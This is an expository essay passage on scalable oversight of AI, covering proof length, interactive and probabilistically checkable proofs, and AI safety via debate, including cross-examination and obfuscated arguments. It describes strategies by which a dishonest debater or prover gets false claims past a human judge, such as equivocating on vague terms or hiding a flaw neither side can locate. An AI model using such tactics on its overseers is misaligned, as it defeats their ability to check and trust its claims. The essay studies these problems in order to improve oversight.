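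If *S* had such a proof, Peano arithmetic could also prove that the proof exists, which would refute *S* and make Peano arithmetic inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, *S* has no proof that short and is therefore true.

That argument takes a few lines, but it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. It can still prove *S* by going through every text of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none is a proof of *S*. A checker who accepts the assumption can therefore use the short argument, while one who doesn't needs a proof too long for anyone to write down.

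An overseer could face the same choice with an AI system whose short argument rests on a principle that the overseer has no reason to believe. The argument may become impossibly long without the principle, but if the system keeps it, the principle itself has to be established, which might be no easier than establishing the original claim.

### Boolos's curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos published the most vivid example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). It uses a function *f* of two whole numbers with three rules:

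- *f*(1, *x*) = 2*x*
- *f*(*n*, 1) = 2
- *f*(*n* + 1, *x* + 1) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*n* + 1, *x*))

By the third rule, each entry in a row comes from feeding the entry before it into the row above. For example, *f*(3, 4) = *f*(2, *f*(3, 3)) = *f*(2, 16) = 2¹⁶. The first four rows begin:

| | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(1, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| *f*(2, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
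| *f*(3, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| *f*(4, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

The third entry of the fifth row already equals *f*(4, 4), the tower in the bottom corner. Boolos's conclusion concerns the fifth entry, *f*(5, 5).

His other two premises are the facts from the lemma example, that *D* holds of 1 and that if it holds of a number, it holds of the next. The conclusion is that *D* holds of *f*(5, 5). Almost anybody who follows the question will agree, because *D* holds of 1, 2, 3 and every whole number after that, and *f*(5, 5) is a whole number, however large.

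First-order logic can talk about everything under discussion, but with these premises alone it can't express "everything you reach by starting at 1 and repeatedly adding 1". The direct derivation therefore has to climb to *f*(5, 5) one step at a time. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) quotes Boolos's bound for the system in Benson Mates's textbook *Elementary Logic*: every derivation has at least *f*(4, 4) symbols. That number is far larger than a tower of five twos, which itself far exceeds the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

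Second-order logic can also talk about all sets of numbers, and that makes a short proof possible:

1. Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and contains *x* + 1 whenever it contains *x*. Let *N* be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. *N* is itself inductive.
2. The first row of *f* stays inside *N*. It starts at 2 and goes up by 2 each time.
3. Suppose row *n* stays inside *N*. Row *n* + 1 starts at 2, which is in *N*. Each later entry comes from feeding a member of *N* into row *n*, so it is in *N* too.
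4. By steps 2 and 3, the rows that stay inside *N* include the first, and the next one after any that does. The numbers of those rows therefore form an inductive set, which contains all of *N*, including 5.
5. So *f*(5, 5) is in *N*. The things that have property *D* also form an inductive set, so they include everything in *N*, and *D* holds of *f*(5, 5).

Ketland split a version of this argument into fourteen lemmas, which the proof assistant Isabelle verified quickly. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), first-order lemmas wouldn't shorten the proof in the same way, because the necessary lemma quantifies over properties.

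The key to the proof is the concept *N*. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of several automated higher-order theorem provers on Boolos's problem. The provers failed without help. When the researchers supplied only a definition of the property that *f*(*x*, *y*) belongs to every inductive set, the provers found the lemmas themselves, and one of them, E, found a proof in a few milliseconds.

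Boolos argued that because we recognise the inference as valid so readily, no standard first-order system can be a good model of how we recognise logical consequences. This supports premise 3 somewhat, because one step that a person can judge may replace an astronomical number of formal steps. But people can take that step only because they learned the concept of a whole number as children, and they have had no such preparation for a concept that an AI system formed in training.

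### Experts and their experience

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into a similar difficulty when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. They observe in *Debate update* that an expert is often justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. The expert's more sophisticated concepts allow a much more compact argument. Without those concepts, the argument may become far longer and look nothing like the reasoning that led the expert to the answer.

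So far this resembles Boolos's inference, but Barnes and Christiano add a second difficulty. An expert may trust a concept because of experience or an intuitive sense of how to use it, without having an argument for it from simpler principles. Anyone who accepts second-order logic can confirm that Boolos's one-line definition of *N* works, but a doctor who recognises an illness at a glance may be relying only on experience with thousands of earlier patients, with no definition or proof to check.

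Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. Debate is a way of verifying step-by-step reasoning. But an AI system's knowledge might come mostly from generalising, and then its honest reason for believing something could be "this resembles many examples in my training data". Giving that reason in full would mean presenting the examples and arguing that they support the conclusion.

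A hospital can also check a doctor by comparing the doctor's diagnoses with later test results. A good record is a short certificate that the doctor's judgement is reliable, but it helps only if the answers eventually become known and the new case resembles the old ones. Neither condition holds for an overseer who wants to know the consequences of an unprecedented plan.

### Why a polynomial factor is little comfort

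Perhaps the longer argument can't be much longer. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who study debate using complexity theory, considered the objection that some computations may not break down into steps that people can judge. They answered it with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) can simulate any physically possible computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. On this view, human judgement and whatever an AI system does are both computations, so there can be only a polynomial difference between how the system does something and how a person could do it.

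If the thesis is true, that refutes the strongest form of the complaint, although quantum computers may be an exception to the thesis. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted a weaker form. If the polynomial is *n*¹⁰⁰, an argument of ten steps would become one of 10¹⁰⁰ steps, and the version that people can judge may be too long even for the AI system to produce.

Even much smaller powers make an argument slow to check. Squaring the length of a 100-step argument gives 10,000 steps, which take about a month of full-time reading at a minute a step. Cubing it gives a million steps, which take years.

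An argument's full length could be a high power of its original length when its concepts rest on other concepts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a model in which the AI system answers questions that people can't, and each of those questions expands into a larger number of simpler ones. If an argument has *t* steps and each expands into *t* simpler steps, the full version has *t*² steps. With *k* levels in all, it has *t*ᵏ. If *t* is 100 and there are five levels, the full version has 10 billion steps, which would take about 80,000 working years to read.

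The pigeonhole principle is a real case where an overseer learns very little about an argument of ordinary size from knowing that its length is polynomial. Ketland reports an estimated upper bound of *n*²⁰ for the size of Buss's proof, and comments that such proofs are generally unfeasible in practice. At *n* = 100 this bound is 10⁴⁰, whereas 2¹⁰⁰ is only about 10³⁰, and *n*²⁰ is larger than 2ⁿ for every *n* from 2 to 143. The actual proofs may be much shorter than the bound, and the comparison ignores a further polynomial factor in the size of the resolution proof.

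Complexity theorists usually treat polynomial time as a stand-in for feasibility, a convention known as the Cobham–Edmonds thesis. In *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) point out that this thesis has received far less scrutiny than philosophers and logicians have given the original Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what is computable at all.

Boolos's inference is consistent with the polynomial argument, even though its first-order proofs are longer than any reasonable polynomial would permit. A Turing machine can quickly check the short second-order proof by applying the rules of second-order logic. The proof becomes enormously long only if the checker doesn't use those rules and needs a first-order proof instead. A checker can therefore use a simulation that takes little computation to confirm that a system followed its rules, but this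 leaves open whether the rules are any good.

The same applies to a neural network. A network that uses a trillion parameters per token (a word or part of a word) performs roughly two trillion multiplications and additions to produce each one. A person could in principle check them all, but at one operation a second this would take about 63,000 years. They would then know what the network's output was but have no new reason to think it true. For that, they would need an argument that the network's learned concepts accurately represent the world, and the extended Church–Turing thesis doesn't limit how long that argument is.

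### Teaching the concept first

One reply is that a system could teach the overseer a concept once, and the overseer could then use it to follow many short explanations. Suppose the concept takes 200 hours to learn and cuts the time needed to follow each explanation from 20 hours to one. The overseer saves 19 hours per explanation, so the total saving exceeds the learning time from the eleventh explanation onwards.

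People already deal with long inferential distances by learning the missing concepts. This works very well in logic, where a student who has learned what *N* is can use it for other fast-growing functions. It is unclear whether people can learn concepts that come from a system more capable than any human teacher.

The best evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal representations for concepts that went beyond those in human games. They kept the ones that another neural network could learn from examples and tried to teach some of these to four grandmasters.

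AlphaZero has no language, so the researchers taught with puzzles. The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new positions for the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44, an average gain of about 22 percentage points. The puzzles failed to convey at least one concept.

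These players learned something from a superhuman system without a definition or a proof, so the result is more relevant to learned concepts than anything in formal logic. But there were only four players, all among the best in the world, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with that type of puzzle. The selection also favoured concepts that were easy to teach, whereas an overseer would worry most about concepts that the other network couldn't learn.

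The scores also measured whether the players found AlphaZero's moves. An overseer needs to judge whether a system's argument is correct, which is a different skill. The grandmasters had good reason to trust AlphaZero's solutions because it wins its games. As with the doctor, this track record was evidence that the concepts were sound, but an overseer judging a new kind of plan wouldn't have a track record to rely on.

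Go is a larger but less direct case. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues as showing that human players improved by learning from superhuman programs and breaking with traditional strategies. Like chess, Go has clear rules and a winner at the end of every game, so a player who misunderstands a new idea soon finds out.

Language models could in principle explain their concepts in words. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It would work out what a player already understands, coin a name such as "super_chess_37" for a new concept, set puzzles suited to the player and answer questions. The proposal draws on research in which a new word lets people and a model discuss the model's own concepts, such as its notion of a "good" answer.

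A coined word of this kind serves much the same purpose as the definition that Benzmüller and colleagues gave their provers, but it is riskier because the player has to infer its meaning from examples, whereas the provers received an exact definition. If the player inferred a slightly different meaning, they would misunderstand an explanation that used the word, even though it was short and easy to follow.

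Results with current language models are less encouraging than the proposal. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tried to teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. Participants trained on electrical circuits, then faced problems with a related structure in two other domains. Some learned by themselves, some received explanations from a pipeline that used a language model, and others received short explanations by experts. The paper concluded that the model-written explanations were not yet enough to teach the strategy.

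How much a shared concept shortens an argument also depends on whether people apply it correctly outside the cases in which they learned it. *Transferable XAI* (2026) describes two ways this can go wrong with explanations of AI systems. People who carry over too little from earlier explanations have to start again, and those who carry over too much misunderstand the new system. The second mistake is worse for oversight because the person believes they have followed the argument.

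With teaching, the length of an explanation depends mainly on how many new concepts the overseer must learn, and each additional conclusion adds little. If systems keep forming new concepts as they become more capable, the 200 hours of teaching will recur, and a concept that rests on five others the overseer hasn't learned may take over a thousand hours to teach before the first short explanation is possible.

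## Checking a long argument by reading a small part of it

An overseer may understand every concept in an argument and still have a million steps to check. Sometimes the overseer can skip nearly all of them, and the amount to read stays small even as the argument grows. Reading a few steps at random could easily miss a single bad one, so the overseer needs either questions that turn almost any false claim into a visible error, or a second prover with a reason to point to the bad step.

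### Checking a matrix product

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the answer with a few million. To see how it works on small matrices, suppose *A* has rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), *B* has rows (5, 1) and (2, 6), and a prover claims that their product *C* has rows (16, 20) and (13, 26), where the 26 should be 25.

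The checker picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is right, the two are always equal. With *r* = (1, 1):

- *Br* = (5 + 1, 2 + 6) = (6, 8)
- *A*(*Br*) = (2 × 6 + 3 × 8, 1 × 6 + 4 × 8) = (36, 38)
- *Cr* = (16 + 20, 13 + 26) = (36, 39)

The results differ, so the checker rejects *C*. The column (0, 1) would also have exposed the error, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) would not.

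A single check catches an error with probability at least one half for matrices of any size. Suppose an entry in column *j* of *C* is wrong. Changing the *j*th entry of *r* from 0 to 1 changes the two sides by different amounts in the row containing that entry, so the two sides can't be equal both times. Twenty independent checks miss the error with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million, and take at most 60 million multiplications for the large matrices.

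The prover has to compute *C* by some method, but the checker doesn't need to know which. The checker reads every entry of the three matrices without following any of the billion multiplications.

### Checking a sum with a trillion terms

That checker still has to read the whole answer. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol for sums with far too many terms for a checker to read. The prover claims to know the total of a polynomial *g* over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 40 variables, the sum has about 1.1 trillion terms.

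Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* + 3*xy*. When *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, its four values are 0, 1, 1 and 5, which add up to 7. Suppose the prover claims the sum is 9. Both parties do arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, although no number in this example reaches 101.

1. The checker asks for *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 5*x* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, which would give the prover away. So the prover sends 7*x* + 1, whose values there are 1 and 8.
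2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 10. The prover's formula gives 71, whereas the true one gives 51. The prover now has to defend the claim that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 71.
3. The checker asks for *g*(10, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The true formula is 31*y* + 10. The prover sends 31*y* + 20, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 71 as required.
4. The checker picks a random number for *y*, say 2. The prover's formula gives 82. The checker works out *g*(10, 2) = 10 + 2 + 60 = 72 and rejects the claim.

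The prover could have escaped detection if the checker had picked 0 for *x*, where the false formula and the true one agree. Two different straight lines agree for at most one value, so a false claim escapes detection with probability at most 1/101 in each round, and at most about 2 per cent over both rounds. Using a larger prime can make this probability as small as needed.

With 40 variables, the checker reads 40 short formulas and evaluates *g* once, while the prover has to add up the trillion terms. The prover must send each formula before learning the random number used to test it, because a prover who knew in advance that the checker would pick 10 and 2 could make a false claim pass. So a record of the conversation convinces the person who chose the random numbers but might not convince anyone else, whereas anyone can check the factors of 8,051 by multiplying them.

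The protocol can also count the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. The prover and checker turn the formula into a polynomial by writing "*x* and *y*" as *xy*, "not *x*" as 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" as 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The polynomial equals 1 when an assignment satisfies the formula and 0 when it doesn't, so adding its values over all assignments gives the number that satisfy the formula. If the sum is 0 (modulo a prime larger than the number of assignments), no assignment satisfies it. Some claims of this form probably have no short certificate in any proof format, but a short conversation can establish any of them.

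### IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem

IP, for "interactive proof", is the class of problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier that asks questions and makes random choices. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir extended the sum-check idea to prove that the two classes are equal.

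A typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on, up to a limited number of moves. A written certificate might need an enormous list of replies, but Shamir's verifier never has to read one. The protocol turns "for every" into multiplication and "there is" into the formula for "or", then checks the result one variable at a time, with extra steps to keep the formulas from growing too long. The verifier reads a polynomial number of short messages, while the prover in general has to work through the whole tree of possible games.

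The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which complexity theorists proved in the early 1990s, removes the need for a back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The prover rewrites an ordinary NP certificate in a longer form, and the verifier reads a few bits of it at random positions. The number of bits doesn't grow with the certificate. Three bits are enough to catch a false claim with some fixed probability, and the verifier can repeat the check to raise that probability.

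Reading random parts of the text works here because the new form spreads every error over much of it. One simple encoding replaces a string of bits with a list that records, for each possible selection of its bits, whether the selection contains an odd number of ones. The strings 1011 and 1001 differ in one of four bits, but their lists differ in eight of sixteen entries. These lists become far too long for real certificates, so proofs of the theorem use more compact encodings, along with tests that the text is close to a valid encoding.

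The prover must already have the ordinary certificate, and rewriting it takes polynomial extra work. In principle, somebody could rewrite the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples so that a checker needed to read only a few hundred bits. But the prover has to finalize the rewritten text before learning which positions the checker will read.

### When the steps need human judgement

In the sum-check example, *x* and *y* stood for 0 or 1, but the checker finished by evaluating *g*(10, 2). It could do this because it had a formula for *g*. Suppose instead that *g*(*x*, *y*) is a person's verdict on whether a contract is fair, where *x* and *y* record whether each of two optional clauses is included. The checker can ask the person about the contract with or without either clause, but nobody can judge a contract for which *x* is 10.

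In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers queries and whose workings the protocol can't inspect. A human-judgement oracle answers as a person would. A proof system relativizes if its guarantees still hold no matter which oracle the computation can query.

IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that if the prover and verifier both have access to an oracle with random answers, IP is almost certainly smaller than PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the PCP theorem also fails with black-box oracles. So these results about checking long computations don't cover arguments whose steps rest on human judgement.

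This limit applies beyond the algebraic method. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof system with a single prover can relativize for all computations. The difficulty comes from computations whose result depends on every answer the oracle gives. Suppose the claim is that a million human judgements include an even number of yeses. If the prover misreports one judgement, the result changes, and a checker who asks 1,000 of the questions again has a one in a thousand chance of finding the false report. Chen and colleagues built single-prover protocols for computations that can tolerate some wrong answers, so those protocols don't cover this example.

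A second prover who knows which judgement is false can name it, so the checker needs to ask only one question. Chen and colleagues say the need for proof systems that relativize drove researchers to study debate. They quote the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute as saying that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. That requirement seems too strong for tasks like formal mathematics, where a program can check every step, but about right for policies and contracts.

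### Two provers and a judge

A debate about prime numbers shows how an opponent can direct the judge's reading. The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are seven. Irving and colleagues describe a protocol in which she has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and her opponent, Bob, chooses the half where she is lying.

| Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob's challenge |
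|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but if the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to choose. For the numbers below 2⁴⁰, the debate takes forty rounds, and the judge checks forty additions and tests whether one number is prime.

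Irving and colleagues proved a general version in 2018. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* and considered questions of the form

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …),

which means "there is a statement *x*₀ such that, for every reply *x*₁, there is a statement *x*₂, and so on, for which the judge decides in favour". One debater chooses the statements that follow "there is", and the other chooses those that follow "for every". If both play perfectly for a polynomial number of turns, debate can answer every question in PSPACE.

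Debate reaches PSPACE, the same class that a single prover can reach with Shamir's protocol, but it does not need algebra. The debaters make ordinary statements, and *H* runs once, on the debate that actually took place. *H* can query an oracle during that run, so the result relativizes.

Debate can also test claims that something is the best option, for which certificates are often long or unavailable. In an example from "AI safety via debate", Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob names Bali as a better choice. The judge then compares those two instead of surveying every destination. If the judge can rank any pair of destinations, perfect play in this two-move debate finds the best one.

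The judge might need to hear more moves to rank the two answers correctly. For example, Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The debate continues until one side gives up, even if the judge feels sure earlier, because a judge who forgot about passports would have felt sure after hearing "Bali". A debater who switches to a new answer, such as Hawaii, loses. None of this helps with Wentworth's refrigerator example, since a buyer may be unable to rank even two refrigerators.

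The 2018 theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. The judge's part in the prime-counting debate is short, but Alice needs exact counts, and so does Bob to choose the right half. Irving and colleagues report that the best known algorithm takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps to count the primes below 2ⁿ. For *n* = 200, the debate takes 200 rounds, but the counting takes about 10³⁰ steps. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and didn't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

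### Cross-examination

The prime-counting debate works because everybody agrees on what "from 8 to 15" means. In 2019 a team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles before judges who didn't know the subject, and found that dishonest debaters could exploit vague words. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives the example of an iceberg with an air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

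"The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone displaces more water once the air has gone, but the tub overflows only if the total displacement of ice and air increases, and it doesn't. The dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone if the honest debater challenged the claim about displacement, or the ice and air together if the honest debater challenged the overflow.

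Asking for a definition uses up the judge's limited attention, and the dishonest debater can choose whichever answer helps at that point in the dispute. So the team introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier stage of the debate. The copy doesn't know what was argued later. If it says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater can attack the step to the overflow. If it says the term includes the air, the honest debater can attack the claim about displacement. If different copies give different answers, the judge can see the contradiction.

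Developers can easily make such a copy of a language model by running the same model with the later messages removed. People can't forget what they have heard, so the OpenAI team proposed substitutes. One was to have debaters work in pairs and keep one partner out of the room, so that this partner could later answer the same question without knowing what had happened since.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class with exponentially long certificates. Suppose Alice says that three colours are enough to colour an exponentially large network so that no two neighbouring points match. The colouring is too long to write down, but Bob can ask one copy of her for the colour of one point and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. If no valid colouring exists, any fixed set of answers gives some pair of neighbours the same colour, and Bob asks about that pair.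 If the answers aren't fixed, he puts the same question to several copies until two of them disagree. The judge reads answers about at most two points.

Without the copies, Alice could hear the first question before choosing her second colour. Cross-examination therefore forces her to commit to an enormous object, though the judge sees only a tiny part of it. It also requires Bob to know which two points to ask about. Barnes and colleagues assume that both debaters are instances of one system and that each knows everything the other knows, so Bob can predict Alice's answers.

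The team thought cross-examination helped in practice as well, though they said that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

### Forty-three bits

In some models of debate, the minimum amount a judge must read to decide correctly is known exactly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the debate and the input combined, to reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays well.

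Their main protocol starts with a circuit that computes the answer using two-input gates such as "and" and "or". Alice, who argues for "no", writes out the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her values or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, the value Alice gave it and the values of its two inputs.

Here is a circuit with four gates and inputs *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 1, *x*₃ = 0 and *x*₄ = 1:

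| Gate | What it computes | Correct value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | *x*₃ and *x*₄ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | gate 1 or gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | gate 3 and *x*₄ | 1 | 0 |

Gate 4 gives the final answer, which Alice falsely claims is 0. Her value for gate 4 follows from her value for gate 3, so Bob names gate 3, which takes two bits because there are four gates. The judge then reads three more bits, sees that "1 or 0" can't be 0, and decides against her.

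Alice can choose where to put the error, but she can't avoid making one. If every gate followed from its inputs, the last gate would have the correct value. If she wrote the correct value there, 1, Bob would point to it and win, because she is arguing for 0. In general, the judge reads at most

log₂(number of gates) + 3

bits. For a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, about 1.1 trillion, that is 43 bits, or less than six characters of ordinary text. Forty of them give the location of the disputed gate, so a circuit twice as large requires only one more bit.

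The debaters could instead work backward through the circuit from the last gate, choosing one of the current gate's inputs at each layer, much as they narrowed the range in the prime-counting debate. The judge then reads one bit per layer and one bit of the circuit's input. That is fewer bits if the circuit is shallow, but if the trillion gates form a million layers, the judge has to read a million bits instead of 43.

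No protocol can do much better in general. If a judge reads *k* bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, there are fewer than 2ᵏ positions the judge could read across all possible inputs. If the answer can depend on any of *n* input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* of them, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge make random choices could lower this minimum by at most three bits.

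The more general theorem is that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the input. To prove one direction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an ordinary debate before a polynomial-time judge. Alice then writes out every gate of the judge's computation and Bob points to an error in it, so the judge only has to check that one place.

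The paper assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. This assumption hardly matters in the four-gate protocol, because an honest debater only has to evaluate the circuit once, but it matters more for some problems in PSPACE, which may take exponential time to solve. The paper leaves open how many bits a judge needs when the debaters have limited computing power or when the steps require human judgement.

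One argument is that the effort required of people grows only with log *n*, but bits are a poor measure of a human judge's effort. Anyone can check that "1 or 0" is 1. If the disputed step is whether a medical trial has a serious flaw, the judge may have to read fifty pages to settle it, even though the step's location may still take 40 bits to state. The result limits how many places the judge looks at, which helps only if each place is simple enough to judge on its own.

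### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had addressed both of the open questions for a different measure, the number of human judgements, in their 2023 paper. They call a debate doubly efficient when the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less. The simplest version with cross-examination has three steps:

1. Alice writes a full transcript of the reasoning, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever a step needs human judgement.
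2. Bob points to a step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step, asking for at most one human judgement.

If the reasoning takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, little more than it takes to carry out the reasoning. This holds even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The verifier's time grows with log *T* multiplied by the length of a single question to the human judge. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*.

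The debaters predict human answers from what they learned in training, and only the verifier asks a real person. The 2018 theorem did not limit how much work the honest debater might have to do, so it did not rule out that an honest system with realistic computing power would lose to a dishonest one.

Legislators could use this method to check laws. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York State laws in which a few phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for them didn't notice. If an equally skilled opponent of Moses had gone through the drafts and picked out those phrases, the legislators could have read just those. A law written by an AI system could be checked the same way, without expert lawyers reading every line.

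The three-step protocol assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. To relax this assumption, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice predict a probability instead. In their example, she reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw. She predicts that three-quarters of raters would agree about the flaw. If Bob challenges the prediction, the verifier asks raters and checks whether the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. If Bob doesn't challenge it, the debaters jointly generate a random number, so that neither can control it, and use it to draw an answer with the predicted probability before moving on to the next step.

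Small errors in these probabilities can add up. The number of human judgements therefore depends on a constant *K*, which limits how much the final result can change when the individual probabilities change slightly. Suppose a conclusion stands only if raters approve all 1,000 steps. If they approve each step 99.99 per cent of the time, all the steps pass about 90 per cent of the time, but at 99.9 per cent, this falls to about 37 per cent. A change of 0.09 percentage points in each step's approval rate changes the result by more than fifty percentage points, so *K* must be nearly 600. The number of judgements grows with *K*², which would be about 350,000 here, so checking all 1,000 steps would take less work.

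The guarantee is useful when the conclusion doesn't depend so delicately on each answer. Even then, the constant can be large. With *K* = 1, the protocol as written has the verifier collect 192 × 150² × ln 100 samples, or about 20 million, to settle one challenge. The researchers presumably chose these constants to simplify the proof, and a version they checked in Lean uses different ones, so the theorem isn't an estimate of how much work a real debate would take.

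The protocol also covers problems where the AI system must find the answer itself. Alice first gives a solution, such as a research plan with a justification for each part. The debate is then about whether her solution would pass an extensive human check. This extends the idea of an NP certificate to claims that rest on human judgement, provided a person with enough time could verify the certificate.

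That condition brings back the problem of missing concepts. If 100 steps of Alice's own reasoning become 10 billion steps that a person can judge, she has to write out all 10 billion before Bob can choose one. At 50 tokens a step, that is 500 billion tokens for a single answer. The judge still has little to read, but premise 4, that the system can find and present the certificate, may fail. Recursive debate would avoid most of the writing by expanding only the disputed steps, but it fails when neither debater can tell which step is false.

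### What the judge's acceptance rests on

Suppose that in the trillion-gate debate Bob names a gate and the judge finds that Alice's value for it is correct. If Bob had picked the gate at random, this check would be almost no evidence that the other gates are correct, since it would almost certainly have missed a single false one. It is good evidence only because Bob would have won by naming a false gate and so had a strong incentive to find one.

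The judge can't reasonably be more confident in Alice's answer than in Bob's ability and willingness to find an error. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable AI systems with the right incentives, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Using two copies of the same model makes their abilities equal, but the copies may share a blind spot. If Alice makes an honest mistake about a medical trial, Bob may make the same mistake and so fail to point it out.

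Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. They defended this as a rule for setting incentives. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy under the rule, then honesty is the best strategy, however the judge would rule between two liars. They hadn't worked out how the assumption would affect training, when both debaters might well be dishonest for a while.

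Human judges would do most of their reading in training. Once the system is in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate, but without human feedback, and trust Alice's output unless Bob pointed out a flaw. People would rely on the debaters to keep behaving as they did when they were being judged.

If all these conditions hold, the judge has good grounds for accepting the conclusion but barely understands it. In the caffeine debate, the judge might accept the review based on what raters think of one rejected study, without learning how many other studies the review included or how large an effect they found. After reading one disputed phrase in a draft law, a legislator could be justified in believing that the law gives nobody secret powers and still be unable to explain what it does.

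## Obfuscated arguments: a flaw that neither side can locate

A judge who checks only the step that Bob names relies on Bob to know which step is wrong. But people can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it fails, as can happen with a "proof" that 1 = 2. If Bob can't find the error, he can't direct the judge to it, and Alice may get a false conclusion accepted.

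### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in 2020 while continuing OpenAI's physics debates. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that they used online workers who knew little physics as judges, to imitate the gap in knowledge between an AI system and its overseer. Some of the first judges paid little attention, so the researchers added a screening test that required each judge to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

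The debates were recursive, meaning that the debaters split a claim into subclaims and pursued only one disputed subclaim in each round, so nobody had to write out the full tree. In each round, both debaters answered a question and supported their answers with subquestions, one of which became the topic of the next round. They went on until they reached something simple enough for the judge, whose verdict on it decided the whole debate.

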